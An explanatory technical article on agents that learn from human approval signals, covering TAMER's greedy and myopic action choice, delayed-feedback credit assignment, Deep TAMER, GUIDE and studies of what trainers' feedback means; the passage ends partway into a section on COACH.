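# Acting greedily on a learned model of human approval: when it produces good behaviour and when it fails

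## Learning from a trainer's approval: the setting and the algorithm

In interactive shaping, a person teaches an agent (a computer program that observes its situation and acts in it) by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval. The term comes from the psychology of animal learning, where a trainer shapes an animal's behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to what she wants. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed one such method, *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict how much its trainer will approve of each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This rule doesn't make the agent try actions for which it currently predicts less approval, but its designers found that the trainer's disapproval is often enough to push it towards something new.

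Their first test was Tetris, a puzzle game in which four-block shapes fall one at a time into a grid and a row disappears once it is full. A person watches the program play and, while one piece falls, judges where the program put the previous one. She can press "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove, press several times to make the signal stronger, or press nothing. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) reports experiments in which nine people trained agents this way without being told how the program learned. The written instructions, which Knox and Stone put online, gave trainers two tips. The first was to punish anything that belongs to a bad habit. The second was that if a move they wanted never appeared, they should give more disapproval and less approval until it did, and then reward it heavily.

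Shaping requires only that the trainer can tell good behaviour from bad when she sees it. To teach by demonstration, she must be able to perform the task herself, which rules out most people if the task is flying a helicopter. To teach by advice, she must be able to say what went wrong.

### The problem without a reward function

A state describes the agent's situation. In Tetris, it consists of the blocks on the board and the piece about to land. An action is something the agent can do in a state. Tetris researchers usually define an action as the choice of a piece's final resting place, and Knox and Stone did the same. A policy, written π, is a rule for which action to take in each state.

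The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, write it as {S, A, T, R, γ, D}. S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, T gives the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and D is the distribution of starting states. R is the reward function, which attaches a number, the reward, to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state and action are all one needs to know: the earlier history adds nothing. The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. It enters the definition of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards:

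Q(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

A reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.73 when γ = 0.9 and by 0 when γ = 0. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods an agent uses to improve its return through experience.

In an ordinary MDP, the reward function determines which policies are best. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer to determine this instead, so they removed the reward function and used an MDP\R (an MDP without R), a notion they borrowed from work on learning by demonstration. In Tetris, for example, pieces still fall and rows still clear, but nothing on the board counts as good or bad for the agent until the trainer reacts.

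In the interactive shaping problem, as Knox and Stone state it, an agent receives a sequence of state descriptions and must choose an action in each state. A human trainer, who understands some predefined measure of performance, observes the agent and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers h₁, h₂, … that correlate with her assessment of recent state-action pairs. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, by that measure, from this information. On a web page about *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, Knox explains that the measure is predefined so that researchers can compare algorithms, and that the broader goal is an agent that people can shape to any task.

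Because the definition uses the word "correlate", the trainer's numbers need not equal the quality of the behaviour. They also need not arrive regularly, and the agent has to maximise a performance it cannot measure.

### The approval model and the greedy loop

Knox and Stone's solution starts from a hypothetical human reinforcement function H, which gives a number for the approval the trainer would express for each action in each state. The agent estimates H with an approval model, Ĥ. (Their later papers use the term "human reward" and write the model as R̂_H.) The agent learns Ĥ by ordinary supervised learning, with state-action pairs as the examples and the trainer's numbers as the labels to predict.

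Ĥ does not have to reproduce those numbers exactly. It has to rank the actions within each state as H does:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

If that holds, an agent that maximises Ĥ behaves the same as one that maximises H. It is enough, though, for the trainer's favourite action to have the highest Ĥ in every state. This also explains why the model takes the action as an input. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) reports that a model of approval for states alone produced no appreciable learning. The paper's explanation is that a trainer would then have to put all the states in the right order, whereas with state-action pairs she only has to make the best action come first in each state.

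The greedy version of the algorithm repeats this loop at every time step:

1. Read the feedback h, the total of the trainer's signals since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, compute the prediction error for the previous action: h − Ĥ(s, a).
3. Update Ĥ so that this error shrinks.
4. Observe the new state, compute Ĥ for every available action, and take the action with the highest value.

In Tetris the model is linear. A vector f of features describes a placement by how it changes the board (the heights of the columns, the height differences between neighbours, the number of holes under the blocks), and the predicted approval is the weighted sum w · f. After feedback the agent changes its weights by the rule

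w ← w + α × error × f,

where α is a small step size. Suppose a placement leaves two new holes and the trainer presses "n". The weight on holes falls, and with it the predicted approval for every placement that would make a hole, on any board. Without this kind of generalisation the method would be hopeless, since a grid of 10 by 20 cells allows some 2²⁰⁰ arrangements and the trainer has about a quarter of an hour.

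All the weights start at zero, so at first every placement has the same predicted approval. The 2008 agent breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly before training and gives the trainer varied moves to react to. Knox and Stone note that, because the trainer judges a placement while the next piece is already falling, the agent may repeat an unwanted move once before the correction reaches it.

The 2009 algorithm updates Ĥ only if h is not zero, because a silent trainer may be looking elsewhere or may have left because she is satisfied with the agent. If silence counted as a rating of zero, every unwatched step would pull the predictions towards zero, and an agent left to play on would slowly lose what its trainer had taught it. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game out of ten, because they thought they could not improve the agent any further.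 The drawback of the rule is that a trainer cannot use silence to rate an action as neither good nor bad. Knox and Stone departed from the rule in VI-TAMER, a 2014 algorithm that couples the approval model to a planner. There, each new state-action pair starts with a label of zero and enters the model with that label if it receives no feedback.

### Feedback that arrives late

In Tetris, the agent makes less than one placement per second, so a trainer can judge each action separately. Many tasks are too fast for this, including Mountain Car, the other task in the 2009 experiments. In Mountain Car, a simulated car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain the momentum to reach the top of a hill. The car chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer has seen something she likes and pressed a key, it has acted several more times. An agent that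 credited the latest action with her approval would be learning from the wrong example.

In 2008 Knox and Stone had suggested spreading feedback over past actions with a weight that decays exponentially into the past. That gives the largest share to the newest action, which is the one the trainer has had the least time to see. The 2009 algorithm uses a model of human delay instead. Let f(x) be the probability density of the time x, in seconds, between an event and the trainer's reaction to it. For a time step that began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the credit is

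cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, assuming each press targets a single state-action pair. The credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone admit that the assumption will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm from it because neighbouring steps share the credit anyway.

Knox and colleagues based the shape of f on psychological measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button, a task similar to watching an agent and judging it. They proposed a gamma distribution that has zero probability for the first few tenths of a second, then rises quickly and has a long tail. For Mountain Car, they used a simpler uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

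Suppose each step lasts exactly 150 milliseconds and a key press comes just as a step ends. That distribution has a density of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds and zero elsewhere, so each step's credit is 2.5 times its overlap, in seconds, with that interval.

| Step | Seconds before the key press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
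| one earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The agent now forms a weighted sum of the feature vectors of these steps, with the credits as weights, and treats the sum as one training example with label h. Suppose that the model has a separate weight for each of the four state-action pairs, that all the weights are zero, that α is 0.1 and that the trainer has pressed "p" once, so that h = 1. The prediction is 0, so the error is 1. The four weights rise by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375, so the weight for the action the car was taking when the trainer pressed the key does not change.

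Later versions divide the feedback itself, adding each pair's share of h to that pair's label. The same key press would give labels of 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Once a pair is too old to receive more feedback, its label is final and the model trains on it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used this form in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* to train a wheeled robot called Nexi, with a delay window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

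### Two things that "greedy" can mean

Researchers call an agent of this kind greedy, and the word can blur two design decisions that are independent of each other.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. A TAMER agent is myopic (γ = 0), meaning that it maximises the approval it expects for the present action and ignores any approval that later actions may bring. When γ = 0, only the first term of the return remains, so Ĥ serves as both the agent's reward function and its estimate of long-run value. Knox and Stone accepted this myopia because they assumed that the trainer considers an action's consequences before reacting to it.

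An agent explores when it takes an action that looks worse than the best one in order to find out how good it is. A common method is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. ε affects how often the agent departs from that action, and γ affects which action has the highest estimate.

Knox and Stone's recipe for turning Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into a TAMER agent shows the difference. It sets γ to 0 in one step and ε to 0 in another, where they remark that non-greedy choice is also an option. Other combinations are possible. VI-TAMER with γ = 0.99 is far-sighted but does not explore, because it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. An agent that maximised immediate approval but acted at random one time in ten would be myopic and would explore.

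An agent can be greedy in that it doesn't look ahead or in that it doesn't explore. The two senses are easy to confuse because nearly all TAMER agents have been greedy in both. Knox and colleagues use the first sense when they describe greedy choice as equivalent to a discount factor of 0, and the second when they explain that almost all TAMER agents have been greedy because a trainer can punish an agent into trying something else. An agent that never discovers a good action may do as badly as one that disregards the consequences of a bad action, but random actions can fix only the first problem.

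### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

The Tetris trainers competed for a prize, which would go to whoever trained the best player over ten games. The agent chose each placement to maximise predicted approval, and never received the number of cleared rows as a reward.

Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective, which is the quantity the agent maximises, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants done. The agent's designer chooses the learning objective. The trainer decides the task objective, and the agent does not know what it is. An agent may therefore do very well by its learning objective and poorly at the task. In their example, a trainer teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every movement in her direction and no others. If the robot maximises the sum of all the approval it can expect in future, then in certain settings it will typically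 not do what she wants. Neither its optimisation nor her feedback need be at fault, because the problem is that the learning objective does not match the task objective. Knox had already built this match into the definition of the problem in his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, which defines a solution as a way of turning human feedback into an objective whose maximisation generally leads to the behaviour the trainer desires.

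The task objective can be imprecise as well as hidden. From watching trainers, Knox and colleagues had the impression that people seldom have one exact policy in mind and instead have a set of policies they would accept as good enough. The set may grow when trainers are bored or shrink when the agent does better than they expected. This makes experiments harder to control, so the Mountain Car instructions told trainers to continue until the car reached the goal as fast as possible. Before training, they also had to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like.

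The most direct way to test what such an agent has learned would be to compare its behaviour with H, but nobody can write down a trainer's H, and Knox and Stone call measuring against it "impractical to impossible". They instead scored their agents by the reward function they had withheld from the agents, using rows cleared in Tetris and time to the goal in Mountain Car. An agent can score poorly on this measure because it misjudged what its trainer would approve of or because the trainer approved of the wrong things.

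## How greedy agents performed with human trainers

Knox and Stone tested greedy TAMER agents on Tetris and Mountain Car. The agents learned both tasks quickly, but in Tetris they stopped improving early, far below the level of the best programs. It is hard to tell from the data whether greedy choice contributed to this.

### Tetris

Five of the nine Tetris trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. They practised on two agents, and Knox and Stone then recorded a third run of ten games with a fresh one. An untrained agent clears almost no rows, but by the third game the agents were clearing an average of 65.89. Clearing that many rows takes at least 165 pieces, because a row has ten cells and a piece fills four, so a trainer had judged no more than a few hundred placements by then.

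Programs that learn from the game's own score need far more experience. Knox and Stone compared their agents with four published methods. Ramon and Driessens's relational reinforcement learner (RRL-KBR) and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's policy iteration estimate how much reward will eventually follow from a position or a placement. The genetic algorithm of Böhm and colleagues and the cross-entropy method of Szita and Lőrincz search for a policy directly by playing whole games with many sets of weights and keeping the sets that do best.

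| Method | Mean rows at game 3 | Mean rows at peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm's best policy cleared about 8,900 times as many rows as the TAMER agents did, after a thousand times as many games. The table's entry for policy iteration is doubtful. Knox and Stone write in the text of their 2009 paper that this method started from hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 rows a game, and that it reached several thousand after about 50 games. They also tried Sarsa(λ), which adjusts its weights a little after every step, as TAMER does. It reached about 30 rows after hundreds of games.

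Knox and Stone make the modest claim that their agents quickly arrive at a "good" policy (the quotation marks are theirs). The agents play decently after very few games, which is very valuable when each bad trial wears out a robot or loses money. The genetic algorithm is plainly the better choice for anyone with a fast simulator and no hurry.

The score of 66 rows also partly reflects when trainers were satisfied. Feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games stayed about as long. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, so most agents played the rest of the run with a fixed policy, and later changes in the mean came from chance in the order of the pieces. One agent cleared 809 rows in its ninth game, which alone contributed about 90 rows to that game's average.

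This early stopping weakens another of Knox and Stone's claims, that TAMER did not fall to less than half of its best score after peaking, as earlier value-estimating learners did. A model that receives no feedback does not change, so it has little chance to get worse. Knox and Stone also admit in a footnote that their evidence for the claim comes from training by one of themselves, and not necessarily from the nine subjects.

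The peak was this low even though some of the far better programs used the same features and the same kind of linear function. In an informal explanation, Knox and Stone mostly blame updating the weights in small steps of constant size, which had repeatedly failed in Tetris when other researchers used it to learn from the score. They also suspect that a linear function can express an excellent Tetris policy and still be too simple to predict a trainer's approval. The agent only needs to rank placements correctly, but its update rule adjusts the weights to fit the trainer's numbers, and a poor fit can make the ranking wrong.

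Neither explanation includes exploration. The agents may never have tried some placements their trainers would have liked, or trainers who play ordinary Tetris may not have recognised the placements that matter in a game of 100,000 rows. A year later, Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* described a demonstration with an improved algorithm whose final performance was "anecdotally five to ten times as high", which would be about 330 to 660 rows. It did not say what had been improved. If the new agent was still greedy, as nearly all TAMER agents have been, greedy choice cannot have limited the first one to 66 rows.

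### Mountain Car

Mountain Car allowed a closer comparison, because Knox and Stone ran the autonomous learners themselves. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes. An episode was one drive from the valley to the hilltop. The first agent was for practice, and the results combine the second and third. Knox and Stone compared these agents with Sarsa(λ), which used the same kind of linear model over the same features but learned from a reward of −1 for every time step.

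Knox and Stone tuned one version of Sarsa, Sarsa-3, to earn the highest total reward over three episodes, and another, Sarsa-20, to do the same over twenty. They varied the step size, λ and the exploration rate ε one at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the procedure at least fifty times. The autonomous agents' exploration rates were therefore close to the best for total reward, but Knox and Stone did not count the trials used to find them.

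On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than Sarsa-3 throughout. They were faster than Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes and about level with it after that. An agent loses one point at every time step, so its total reward also measures how much time it spent learning. On this measure, the TAMER agents stayed ahead of both Sarsa agents for the whole run. Knox and Stone call these results less dramatic than those in Tetris.

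The agents' performance depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone plotted these results as curves and did not tabulate the scores. They picked the best and worst trainers by their results over all three runs, including the two they then averaged, so some of the gap is luck. Even if all nineteen trainers were equally skilled, the top five would have scored higher than the bottom five.

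The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) later tested TAMER with 209 adults and 352 children at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, as reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*. Participants trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of the Mario video game that researchers use as a benchmark, and the agents learned from both adults and children.

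These results don't isolate the effect of greedy choice. Unlike a Sarsa agent, a TAMER agent learns from a person, ignores later rewards and never explores. Its lead could come entirely from the person. Greedy choice might even have hurt its performance, with the trainer's knowledge more than making up for the loss. Testing this would require the same trainers to train the agent with and without exploration, but the 2009 experiments included no version that explored. Replaying recorded feedback would not work, because trainers would have reacted differently to different actions.

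The trainers had also received advice on a weakness of greedy agents. Those in Tetris had the tip about drawing out a missing move. In the Mountain Car instructions, Knox and Stone asked each trainer, after the twenty episodes of training, to speed up the display and watch fifty more in case the car got stuck. If it did, she was to slow the display quickly, punish the car and watch another fifty. Trainers went through this check with their practice agent first, so they knew the remedy before the runs that counted. People without this advice might get worse results from a greedy agent.

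### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

The Tetris agent received the board as 22 numbers that earlier researchers had found useful, but an agent that receives only screen images has to learn without them. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear approval model with a deep neural network and trained it on the Atari game Bowling. The agent still chose its actions greedily in both senses.

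In Bowling, the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can then spin it once in either direction. The agent's state is the two most recent game images in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers. A trainer gives about a thousand signals in fifteen minutes, which is very little for a large image network to learn from. Warnell and colleagues dealt with this in two ways.

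They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, on game images collected by a program that played at random. The compressing half has 76,035 parameters and turns the two images into 100 numbers. It stays fixed once training with the person begins, so only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions, learns what the trainer approves of.

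The agent also learns from each signal many times. It stores every signal in a replay buffer, along with the actions the signal might refer to. New feedback updates the model immediately, so that the trainer sees an effect. Every ten steps, the agent also draws old feedback from the buffer and learns from it again. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so old feedback accounted for more than two thirds of the updates.

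The treatment of delay changed too. For an action a in state s and a signal h, the error that the network tries to reduce is

ℓ = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where w is the action's credit, calculated as in Mountain Car. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. At 20 steps a second, a single key press therefore serves as a label for about 76 actions, each with a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. This spreads the trainer's opinion over a long stretch of play, most of which she probably did not have in mind.

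Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games, then practised giving feedback for ten minutes and trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. Five others trained the original TAMER, with its linear model, on the same images. Warnell and colleagues also ran two autonomous deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, which learn from the game's score.

The mean score of the Deep TAMER agents passed their trainers' mean after seven minutes. After fifteen minutes it passed the score of a professional game tester, which Warnell and colleagues took from earlier Atari research. Six of the nine agents outscored the people who had trained them, and the other three matched them. Warnell and colleagues published learning curves but no table of final scores. For autonomous methods, they cite scores of 35 to 70 points, out of a possible 270, after training times on the order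 of days. Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in the fifteen minutes.

The agent's win over the professional is more impressive than its win over a trainer who had played only two games. The result also shows that people can train an agent to play better than they do, which they could hardly do by demonstrating the game. However, bowling favours human trainers because points arrive only when the ball reaches the pins. An autonomous learner therefore gets little feedback, while a person can approve of a well-placed figure or a well-timed spin within a few seconds of seeing it. The game also has only four actions, and few of the choices in each roll matter.

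The original TAMER agents failed to learn a useful policy in the same fifteen minutes. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which is too simple for raw pixels. Both kinds of agent were greedy and myopic, so the difference must come from the approval model and how it learns, unless the five trainers were much worse than the nine. In this task, greedy choice worked well enough once the approval model was good enough. The study did not test whether some exploration would have improved Deep TAMER further, since no agent combined the deep model with random actions. Random play was used only before training, to supply the images from which the autoencoder learned.

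### Later systems that look ahead

Deep TAMER can only choose from a short list of actions, because it has to compute Ĥ for each one. An agent that picks a point on a map to walk to has infinitely many possible actions. Zhang, Ji and Chen adapted the method to such tasks in *CREW* (2024), in which 50 people each spent a total of thirty minutes training agents on three games. Their version, c-Deep TAMER, uses a critic network to predict the trainer's feedback and an actor network that learns to output the action with the highest predicted feedback. The agent is still myopic, but the actor only approximates the greedy choice.

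Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, used c-Deep TAMER as a baseline for an agent of a different kind. A GUIDE trainer holds the mouse over a window, and its position gives a rating at every step, so she no longer has to decide when to press a key. GUIDE treats the rating as a reward and adds it to the reward of the task:

rₜ = rₜ(human) + rₜ(task).

A standard algorithm called DDPG then maximises the discounted sum of these rewards with γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away still counts for 37% of its value. Meanwhile, another network learns to predict the ratings. It replaces the trainer after ten minutes, and the agent keeps learning from it for ten more.

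*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) kept this agent but changed how it learns from the ratings after the trainer leaves. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement because they replace the task's reward with predicted approval. GUIDE supplements the task's reward instead.

| Agent | What it maximises | Random exploration | Task reward |
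|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER (2009) | immediate predicted approval | none | withheld |
| Deep TAMER (2017) | immediate predicted approval | none | withheld |
| c-Deep TAMER (2024) | immediate predicted approval, through an actor network | not stated | withheld |
| GUIDE (2024) | long-run sum of human and task reward | not stated | added |
| Pref-GUIDE (2025) | long-run sum, with a reward learned from comparisons once the trainer has left | not stated | added during the trainer's session |

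The third column matters because programmers usually add random noise to the actions of a DDPG agent while it trains. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they did this for either GUIDE or c-Deep TAMER.

Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithms trained agents on three tasks. One was a modified version of Bowling in which the agent decides once per roll where to start the ball, when to steer it and in which direction. In the other two, the agent moves through a maze it can only partly see, to find a treasure or to catch a fleeing opponent. It has 15 seconds, loses 1 point for every step and earns 10 points if it succeeds.

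All the methods did about equally well in Bowling, but GUIDE did best in the mazes. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of DDPG without a trainer and 50 per cent higher than that of c-Deep TAMER. Over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was as much as 40 percentage points higher than c-Deep TAMER's. If the first two figures come from the same maze, c-Deep TAMER, the myopic agent, did worse there with a trainer than DDPG did without one.

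Myopia may explain why c-Deep TAMER lost to GUIDE in some tasks, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. Searching a maze takes foresight, while bowling doesn't, because the player sees the pins fall after each decision. But the two methods also differed in other ways. GUIDE received the 10 points for success, which c-Deep TAMER did not, and these points matter most in the tasks where GUIDE won. GUIDE had a rating for every step, whereas c-Deep TAMER had occasional key presses. GUIDE assumed a fixed delay of one or two seconds, whereas c-Deep TAMER spread each signal over a window. Experiments that vary only the discount factor are better evidence of whether myopia was the cause.

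Zhang and colleagues measured exploration directly, as how much of the treasure maze an agent had uncovered at each step of an episode. After two minutes of human feedback, GUIDE agents with the 15 best-scoring trainers were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG agents without a trainer, although the gap closed later in training. This fits Knox and Stone's view that a person can steer an agent towards new behaviour. However, an agent can uncover a maze without trying actions that look bad, because even a perfectly greedy agent will walk into unseen corridors if its trainer approves of doing so.

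As Knox and Stone saw in Mountain Car, trainers varied in how well their agents performed. People who did better on the cognitive tests, especially on tests that involve mentally rotating and fitting shapes, trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues call the correlation significant (p = 0.001), but the coefficient they print, 7.522, must be a misprint, since no correlation exceeds 1.

Ji and Chen suspected that the ratings themselves were part of the problem. In the data from the 50 GUIDE trainers, they found that a person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. A model trained to reproduce every rating therefore has to fit contradictory labels. They assumed that a trainer's standard holds steady for about five seconds, which covers ten ratings, and turned each group of ten into 45 pairwise comparisons of which stretch of behaviour was better.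 If two ratings differed by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counted as a tie. They then trained the model on these comparisons. A greedy agent also needs only the right ranking of actions, though Ji and Chen compared neighbouring stretches of play, not different actions in the same state.

The agents then continued training without a person, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes. With data from the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, agents trained on comparisons beat those trained on GUIDE's direct prediction of ratings in all three tasks. With data from all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding the treasure. Ji and Chen got their best results by having the models of all 50 trainers vote on each comparison. In both mazes, this even outperformed a reward that experts had written by hand, based on distance and area explored. Every agent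 in the study used DDPG, so the gain came from a better model of what the trainers wanted. Nobody has yet reported how an agent that acted greedily on the same 50 models would perform.

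## What a trainer's feedback means

TAMER's myopia is justified only if trainers judge an action by its long-term effects. Knox and colleagues conjectured in 2009 that they do. In checkers, for example, a trainer may punish a move if she knows it will lead to trouble, even though it loses no piece. The agent then has an easier task than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which must work out which of its many moves deserve credit for a win. They had not tested the conjecture, and the support they offered was TAMER's success in Tetris. That support is weak because a bad placement shows on the board at once, as a hole or a tall column, so a trainer who never thought ahead would often give the same feedback.

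### Four readings of one signal

Suppose a person is training a dog to walk to a house without crossing a flowerbed. The ground is a grid of two rows with four cells each. The lower row contains, from left to right, an empty cell, the start, the flowerbed and the house. The upper row is empty. The dog loses 1 point for every step and 6 more for stepping into the flowerbed. It gains 10 points for reaching the house, which ends the task. If the dog goes up first and then takes the best route, it reaches the house in four steps with 6 points. If it goes left first, the best route takes six steps and it finishes with 4 points. If it goes right first, it crosses the flowerbed and reaches the house in two steps with 2 points.

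The dog steps left and the trainer gives it a number. The number is −1 if she is reporting the immediate reward, and 4 if she is reporting the action value, which is the total reward from this step onwards provided the dog acts optimally afterwards.

Her feedback might also depend on what the dog usually does. The advantage of an action is

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where π is the agent's current policy and V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that this policy takes in state s. Suppose the dog behaves perfectly everywhere except at the start. If it usually goes right there, stepping left has an advantage of 4 − 2 = 2. If it usually goes left, the advantage is 0, and if it usually goes up, −2. Finally, the trainer might simply comment on improvement, with praise for anything better than the dog's previous attempt and a scolding for anything worse.

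| Reading of the feedback | Right | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| Action value | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Advantage, if the dog usually goes right | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Advantage, if it usually goes left | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advantage, if it usually goes up | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Comment on improvement, after it went right | none | praise | praise |
| Comment on improvement, after it went left | scolding | none | praise |
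| Comment on improvement, after it went up | scolding | scolding | none |

Action values are exactly what a greedy, myopic agent needs. Immediate rewards are of little use to it. They keep the dog out of the flowers, but they rate left and up the same and don't guide the dog to the house until it is next to it. They can also mislead the agent. In an example from *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), an agent can go right for 10 points, or left for 4 points and then 10 more. A myopic agent that treats the points as approval goes right and gets 10 points instead of 14.

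For a fixed policy π, advantages rank the actions in a state in the same order as Q^π does, because the same V^π(s) is subtracted from each action's value. The action with the highest advantage may still not be the best one, because Q^π assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy afterwards. If the dog usually got lost in the upper row, going up would have a low advantage until the trainer had fixed that. But switching to the highest-advantage action in every state always improves a policy that is not yet optimal.

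An approval model can mislead the dog even when the trainer is consistent, because it mixes labels from different rows of the table. Suppose the model keeps the latest label for each action, and the dog starts with a habit of going right, which has the label 0. It tries left and gets 2. Once left is its habit, it tries up and also gets 2, so left and up now look equally good. Suppose it then settles on up. The advantage of up is now 0, and if that 0 enters the model, left looks best. The dog goes back to left and gets −2, which leaves right and up tied at 0. It may also have to try right again, and get −4, before it stays with up. Comments on improvement cause a similar problem, since left and up earn the same praise as the dog moves from right to left to up.

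### Rising standards

Knox and colleagues had conjectured that a trainer's standards change. Someone teaching a dog to jump and touch a circle on a wall will at first reward it for approaching the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, she rewards only a touch, and later only a higher touch. They cite Isbell and colleagues' Cobot, a software agent that learned from users' rewards in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO. The users gave it less feedback over time, although it was learning to do what they preferred.

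Their remedy was to give recent feedback more weight, which TAMER's small-step updates already did. This keeps the model's estimate of approval up to date for actions the agent takes often. It helps less with an action that a greedy agent has stopped taking, because that estimate still reflects the trainer's older standards unless feedback on similar actions changes it.

Feedback could also fall because trainers get tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, looked for an effect that tiredness could not produce. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route, and an "alright" dog avoided the green but took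 a detour that began with a step to the left. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

MacGlashan and colleagues programmed the dogs' behaviour instead of having them learn. Each dog behaved in one of the three ways for two episodes, and then in every group the dog behaved like an "alright" dog in the third. The researchers measured how participants rated the first step of the third episode, so everyone was judging the same action in the same place. If feedback depended only on the action's long-run merit, the groups should have given the same ratings.

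| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating | Sign of the advantage over the dog's previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

The people who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the step, and the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group's rating was significantly above zero only on a one-sided test (p < 0.05), but it differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01). This refutes the assumption that feedback depends only on the state and the action.

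MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, but their data fit it only in part. A dog that had always been "alright" was doing no better or worse than usual, so its step had an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest mean rating. That rating was not significantly different from the one given by people who had seen a good dog. Participants seem to have rewarded progress and punished everything else that fell short of the best route.

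A greedy agent is better off with a trainer who loses patience with mediocre behaviour than with true advantages, because the trainer's impatience pushes it towards another action. With true advantages, an agent with a fixed habit would get zero for it, however bad the habit was, so nothing would push it to change.

### COACH

If feedback depends on the policy, an agent can use it to change the policy directly instead of building an approval model. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does this. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is a policy that chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. On average, that estimate equals the advantage. COACH replaces the critic's estimate with the trainer's feedback.

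The version they used in simulations keeps a preference θ(s, a) for each action in each state and acts at random with probabilities

π(s, a) = e^θ(s, a) / Σ_b e^θ(s, b).

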